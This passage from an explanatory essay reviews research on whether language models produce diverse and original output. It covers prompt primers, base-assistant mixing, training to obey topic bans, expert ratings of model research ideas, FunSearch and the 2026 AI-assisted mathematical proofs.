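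The same primers also worked on models that were not used in the training. Claude Sonnet 4.6's number of distinct answers rose from 2.8 to 28.5, and its quality score rose from 90.2 to 94.3. Across four commercial models, the number of distinct answers increased by a factor of 4.5 to 10.

The answering model stays the same, so all of the change is a response to text in the prompt. The result is therefore closer to compliance than the results of the other diversity trials, and it suggests that recent models respond strongly to detailed instructions about how to be different. But a primer can also supply the idea. For the time traveller, one primer asked for an object that should not exist in its era and gave the example of a hand-carved wooden tablet glowing with blue light. Qwen3-8B then described a hand-carved obsidian tablet with pulsing strands of metal. Each of the 64 answers had its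 own primer, so much of the variety came from the second model.

### Combining a base model with an assistant

Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2026), in *CREATIVEINSTRUCT*, trained a single model to combine a base model's variety with an assistant's ability to follow instructions:

1. A base model and an assistant write an answer together. The assistant supplies punctuation and any token that is fairly certain, and the base model supplies tokens where many continuations are plausible.
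2. Software puts a marker at the beginning and end of each stretch that the base model wrote.
3. The researchers fine-tune the assistant on 12,000 of these answers, with the markers included.
4. The finished model writes alone and inserts the markers itself, which should lead it to write more like a base model between them.

The researchers also devised a measure of how much two stories differ in structure. A judge model, GPT-5 mini, represents each story as a graph whose nodes are characters, places, objects and events, with links that show who does what and in which order. It replaces names with labels such as "Character1", then estimates

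distance = changes needed to turn one graph into the other ÷ number of nodes and links in the larger graph

If Mara finds a key in a barn and opens a chest in one story, and Tom finds a key in a cellar and opens a chest in another, the distance between the stories is 0. If three changes would make two graphs match and the larger graph has 12 nodes and links in total, the distance is 3/12, or 0.25. In a check on 100 pairs of stories, the measure was better than the word-based and embedding-based ones at ranking a swap of synonyms as the smallest difference, a change in the order of events as larger, and a completely different story as the largest. The distances are approximate because the judge estimates the number of changes instead of counting them.

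| Model | Story distance before | Story distance after | Relevance before (1–5) | Relevance after (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.366 | 0.545 | 3.99 | 3.39 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.442 | 0.523 | 4.26 | 3.84 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.416 | 0.483 | 4.91 | 4.31 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.453 | 0.498 | 3.36 | 3.02 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.466 | 0.478 | 4.76 | 4.01 |

The stories became more different in all five models, but only slightly in the largest Qwen3 model. They also became less relevant to the prompt in all five, a tradeoff that the story about the bear prince also suggests. A separate score for writing quality rose in four models and fell in Qwen3 32B.

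To test whether the markers mattered, Sahu and colleagues trained other copies of the models on the same answers without them. Llama 3.1 8B still reached a story distance of 0.523, so most of its gain came from the training answers rather than the ability to switch. Qwen2.5 7B reached only 0.456, so most of its gain came from the markers.

Three students compared sets of five stories from the original and retrained Llama models. They judged the retrained model's stories more creative in 70.3% of comparisons and more diverse in 57.4%, although the diversity result was not statistically significant. The students agreed on quality less often than chance would predict, so the researchers discarded those judgements.

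The training prompts covered many kinds of writing and the main test covered only stories, so the gain carried over to a somewhat different task. *CREATIVEINSTRUCT* also reports that training on general writing prompts worked better than training on the same amount of story data. *Scaling Creative Writing Beyond Story-Centric Data with Attribute-Guided Genre Expansion* (2026) supports this finding, since the number of distinct answers on NoveltyBench rose steadily as the researchers fine-tuned a model on more genres, up to 13.

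The retrained model determines when to insert the markers, so a user who asks for a plain summary might also get some base-model writing. Counting the markers with and without a request for originality would show whether the request has any effect on their use. If the count did not change, the model would be more varied by default but no more compliant with such requests.

### Training a model to obey a ban

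The most direct measure of compliance comes from a trial of bans. In *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback*, Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024) trained models to avoid any subject the prompt bans, which they call the pink elephant, and to discuss a named alternative instead. For example, a chatbot for applicants to British universities might be told not to discuss American ones.

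They built the training data in four steps:

1. GPT-4 listed everyday topics and about 2,500 pairs of rival subjects, such as Nike and Adidas.
2. Another model wrote conversations in which the chatbot ended up mentioning the forbidden subject.
3. The same model criticised the chatbot's last reply and rewrote it without the forbidden subject.
4. The original reply became the rejected answer and the rewritten one the chosen answer for DPO.

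Direct principle feedback trains a model directly on pairs of replies and revisions. The two replies in a pair share a conversation and differ mainly in whether they obey the ban, so the model learns that difference more precisely than it would from two unrelated replies. The full dataset had 162,000 conversations, and the test used pairs of subjects that never appeared in training.

Castricato and colleagues measured how often each model mentioned the forbidden subject with and without the ban. The last column therefore shows compliance as defined at the start, with the sign reversed so that a larger number means a more effective ban.

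| Model | Mentions without the ban | Mentions with the ban | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes 7B | 33% | 36% | −3 points |
| OpenHermes 7B, retrained | 34% | 17% | 17 points |
| OpenHermes 13B | 34% | 34% | 0 points |
| OpenHermes 13B, retrained | 34% | 15% | 19 points |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 33% | 25% | 8 points |
| GPT-4 | 33% | 13% | 20 points |

Before training, the ban had no useful effect on either OpenHermes model. Afterwards it cut mentions by about half, close to GPT-4's result. The rate without the ban stayed at 34%, so the models had learned to respond to the instruction rather than simply to avoid these subjects. The skill carried over to subjects they had not seen in training, and scores on general tests changed little. GPT-4 judged the replies, and two of the researchers checked 200 of them, agreeing with it in 94.5% and 98.5% of cases.

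The task was easier than many creative requests because each prompt banned one subject and named its replacement. The researchers left bans on several subjects, or on a whole category, to future work. The problem persisted in some later models, such as the one in Rana's experiment, although the bans in those tests ruled out the natural answer and offered no alternative.

None of the diversity trials includes in its main results a similar comparison of answers given with and without a request for originality. Most of them reward unusual answers whatever the prompt asks for, so the simplest prediction is that their models give more varied answers to every prompt. More variety may suit a request such as "Name a tree", but not a request for medical facts or a standard contract.

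The design of the pink-elephant data suggests how developers could train compliance instead. They could put each creative prompt into the training data twice, once with "be original" and once without. The chosen answer would be a good but rare one in the first case and the best ordinary one in the second. If the training worked, the model would give its usual answers unless a user asked for originality. Developers would still need to compare many answers to each "be original" prompt, because a model could satisfy every pair by learning a single rare answer to each.

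## Evidence from research ideas and mathematics

Most of the outputs discussed so far were stories, metaphors or pictures, and nobody can say for certain whether the idea behind one of those is new. Research ideas and mathematics allow a better test, because experts can look for an idea in earlier publications and a computer can check a proof. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) argues that calling models "the average of the internet" confuses everything a model could write with the particular answers people happen to sample. The same objection may apply to the view that models can only return what they were trained on, which the sameness of the stories, metaphors and pictures might suggest.

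### Research ideas rated by experts

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) asked 49 language-technology researchers to write one idea each on topics such as making models more factual. A system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote ideas on the same topics from the same instructions. Another model then rewrote all the ideas in one style so the wording wouldn't reveal their source, and 79 researchers reviewed them.

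The system did much more than answer once:

1. It retrieved up to 120 related papers for each topic.
2. It wrote 4,000 short ideas per topic. The prompt listed the titles of all its earlier ideas and told it not to repeat them.
3. Software removed near-duplicates.
4. The model expanded the remaining ideas into proposals and compared them in pairs to find the best.

In a third condition, one of the researchers chose the best proposals instead of the model. Reviewers scored everything from 1 to 10.

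| Source of the ideas | Novelty | Feasibility | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 4.84 | 6.61 | 4.68 |
| Model, best chosen by the model | 5.64 | 6.34 | 4.85 |
| Model, best chosen by a researcher | 5.81 | 6.44 | 5.34 |

The differences in novelty were statistically significant and those in feasibility were not. But the study compared the best of thousands of machine ideas with one idea per person. Of the 49 people, 37 thought of their idea on the spot, and on average they ranked it only in the top 43% of their own past ideas. Reviewers also often disagreed. When Si and colleagues used half of the reviewers to sort ideas into strong and weak, the other half agreed 56% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

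The model's ideas were also very repetitive. Only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas per topic remained after duplicates were removed, and the share of new ones kept falling as the model wrote more. The number of distinct ideas may be somewhat higher, because the software treated any two ideas with an embedding similarity above 0.8 as duplicates. Schaeffer and colleagues found that different answers to the same query can exceed that level, although they used other embedding models.

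The topic descriptions asked for "novel" methods, and no group worked without that word. The study therefore measures novelty but not compliance.

### The same ideas after three months of work

Reviewers of a short proposal have to guess how the research would turn out. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) followed up in *The Ideation–Execution Gap* by randomly assigning 43 researchers one idea each to carry out, without telling them whether a person or the model had written it. The researchers, who could change details of the experiments but not the central method, spent 103 hours on average and each wrote a short paper. Another 58 experts then reviewed the papers and code.

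| Source of the ideas | Novelty before | Novelty after | Overall before | Overall after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers (19 ideas) | 4.91 | 4.90 | 4.60 | 3.97 |
| Model (24 ideas) | 5.78 | 4.73 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The model's ideas lost about one point for novelty, significantly more than the researchers' ideas, which lost almost nothing. The two groups of ideas no longer differed significantly on any measure when each idea was counted once.

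The fall in novelty ratings is odd, since the central methods had stayed the same. Reviewers may have recognised familiar methods more easily once they saw them in working code. They may also have marked everything down after disappointing results, since novelty ratings correlated with overall ratings in the first study (0.73). In either case, a high novelty rating for a proposal is weak evidence that the idea is new.

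### Looking for the source

In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) told 13 experts to assume that 50 machine-written research documents had copied from earlier work, and to look for the sources. The documents were 36 new proposals from a slightly reduced version of Si and colleagues' system, four examples that Si and colleagues had published, and ten papers by another system, The AI Scientist.

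The experts gave a 5 if the method matched one or two earlier papers point by point, and a 4 if much of it came from two or three. Gupta and Pruthi then contacted the researchers who wrote those earlier papers. Counting only the cases these researchers confirmed, 24% of the documents scored 4 or 5. The figure was 36% when including cases in which the researchers could not be reached. The experts judged only two of the 50 documents completely original.

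One of Si and colleagues' published examples proposed "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", a way to estimate the uncertainty of a model's answers. Its steps matched those of a 2023 paper one by one, but it used new terms, such as "resonance graph" for the paper's weighted adjacency matrix. A measure based on word sequences would probably have scored the proposal as new.

The system's own check for copying had also passed it. Copying is hard to detect mostly because the source is hard to find. In a test with deliberately copied proposals, Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised 89% of them when given the original paper, but only 51% when it had to search for the original. Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism checker, caught none of the 36 copied proposals it received.

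The 24% is hard to interpret because the experts examined no human-written proposals for comparison. Researchers also reinvent existing methods, much as people in the experiment on unconscious plagiarism offered old suggestions as new. The instruction to assume copying may have raised the scores, and in four cases the researchers who wrote the earlier papers lowered them by two points or more. On the other hand, the experts had limited time and probably missed some sources.

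These studies suggest that a model can write research proposals that experts consider new. However, a substantial minority of such proposals restate existing methods in new words, and most of the rest overlap at least somewhat with earlier work.

### Generating many candidates and checking them

Si and colleagues' system searched among its own ideas but could not reliably tell which were good. Romera-Paredes and colleagues at Google DeepMind described FunSearch in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2023). FunSearch can reliably judge its ideas because it works on problems for which a computer can score any proposed solution.

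One of these is the cap set problem. Take all lists of eight numbers in which each number is 0, 1 or 2. The aim is to collect as many lists as possible without including any three that form a line, which happens when, in every position, their three numbers are either all the same or all different. FunSearch looks for a short program that decides in which order to try the lists:

1. Software gives a language model two of the best programs so far and asks for an improved version.
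2. It runs the new program, which builds a collection.
3. It rejects programs that fail and scores the others by the size of the collection.
4. It stores the good programs and uses them in later prompts.

FunSearch keeps several separate populations of programs so that one early success doesn't take over the whole search. After generating on the order of a million programs, it found a collection of 512 lists, larger than the previous record of 496. It used an ordinary code-writing language model without retraining it for the task, and the prompts did not ask for originality. The novelty came from keeping rare successes and building on them.

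Simple arithmetic shows why checking matters so much. If each idea has a probability *p* of working, then

chance that at least one of *n* ideas works = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If each idea has a probability *p* of 0.001 of succeeding, 4,000 independent ideas have a 98% chance of including at least one success. If only 200 of those ideas are distinct and the rest are repeats, the chance falls to 18%. Repetition therefore makes a search less likely to succeed even with perfect checking, which is one reason methods for increasing diversity could matter outside creative writing.

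### The mathematical results of 2026

Later systems went well beyond finding larger collections. In September 2026 OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) notes that the company wrote the whole result in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

On 6 October OpenAI released hundreds more results, which its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes to an internal model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the results covered 372 of about 4,000 open problems the company had given the model. The model solved 63% of the 372 completely and special cases of another 27%. Most of the results were general proofs, and only 21% were counterexamples, which a program can sometimes find by trying many cases.

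Dent reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026) that most of these results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. The agent could still try and abandon many approaches, since each result took an average of three hours of computing, or very roughly 1 to 20 million tokens, according to Leech and colleagues. The model also produced no result for about nine in ten problems, and by 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14.

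The most famous result followed on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, states that all the zeros of the zeta function (the inputs at which it equals zero), apart from a well-understood set, have a real part of one half. These zeros help mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur.

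The proof was a Lean library of 17 million lines. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day, after checking four things:

- the hypothesis was stated correctly, in a form that experts had already examined;
- the library compiled without errors;
- the theorem it proved was exactly that statement;
- several independent checking programs accepted the proof.

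Rubinstein (2026) ran separate checks, described in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, and found that the proof relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. A rewritten version of about 76,000 lines, posted on 25 November, also passed.

Nobody had proved the hypothesis before, so the model can't have copied a finished proof from its training data. However, Alpöge describes the argument as a descendant of one by Stepanov, who worked on a related problem. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, thinks it is too early to tell whether the proof contains ideas that will help elsewhere, because the proof is so long and rough. The proof may be largely a new combination of known methods, which would still be creative in Boden's sense.

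### How much people guided the work

Alpöge did more than ask for a proof. In a part of the announcement quoted in *Re: Riemann* (Borretti, 2026), he recalls that he had planned since his student days to work on the problem one day, and had tried to learn every tool that might apply. In his account of the work, quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he and Claude combined, at his direction, two quite different ideas from a simplified problem. He then guided Claude to the corresponding situation in the real one. After that, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line."

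Alpöge's main example of Claude's contribution involves theta lifts, operations that carry functions from one mathematical setting to another. The proof applies them in a chain, and Claude suggested a chain of length √*X* for a sum over the numbers up to *X*. A sum up to one million would therefore need about 1,000 lifts. Alpöge expected this to astonish other mathematicians, and he mentions tens of similar moments.

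Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, argues that current AI could not have produced the proof alone, because Alpöge guided it extensively over months. The announcement gives a shorter timeline, from a related OpenAI result on 6 October to the finished proof on 16 November, but the guidance was clearly important. It is harder to say whether it was necessary, because Alpöge's account describes only one successful collaboration. Only further attempts with less guidance could show what Claude would have done without him.

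Claude had much less mathematical help with an earlier result. In August 2026 it failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis but increased the proportion of zeros known to have a real part of one half. Scientific American reports that Claude tried 650 ideas that did not work and had 60 other copies of itself check its approaches, while people offered little more than encouragement such as "keep going". Anthropic describes the result as an unintended by-product of the original request. Two Anthropic mathematicians then examined the work, and Claude and another employee wrote the proof in Lean.

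### Why a proof differs from a story

These results show that models can produce something new. They are much weaker evidence of what happens when someone asks for an original story, because that request differs in several ways from a request for research ideas or mathematics.

Any correct proof of an open conjecture is new, so a familiar answer cannot satisfy a request for one. A request for an original story has thousands of familiar answers that look acceptable, and the model can stop at the first one. The alien-creature prompts in AlienBench fall somewhere between the two, since they named what to depart from but had no test to reject answers that failed to do so.

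Mathematical ideas can also be shown to fail, so Claude could discard 650 that did not work. A model has no similar test to show that its story about a lighthouse keeper is the one it gives everybody. Developers could replace the proof checker with a judge, but the search would then find whatever the judge rates highly. If that judge rated machine-written stories as generously as the one Tutone and colleagues tested, the search would have nothing to improve. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites evidence that model-written reviews of scientific papers also focus less on novelty than expert reviews do.

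A proof also gives all the mathematicians who ask for it what they wanted, even if they all receive the same one. But if fifty novelists ask for an original plot and receive the same one, at most one of them can use it as an original.
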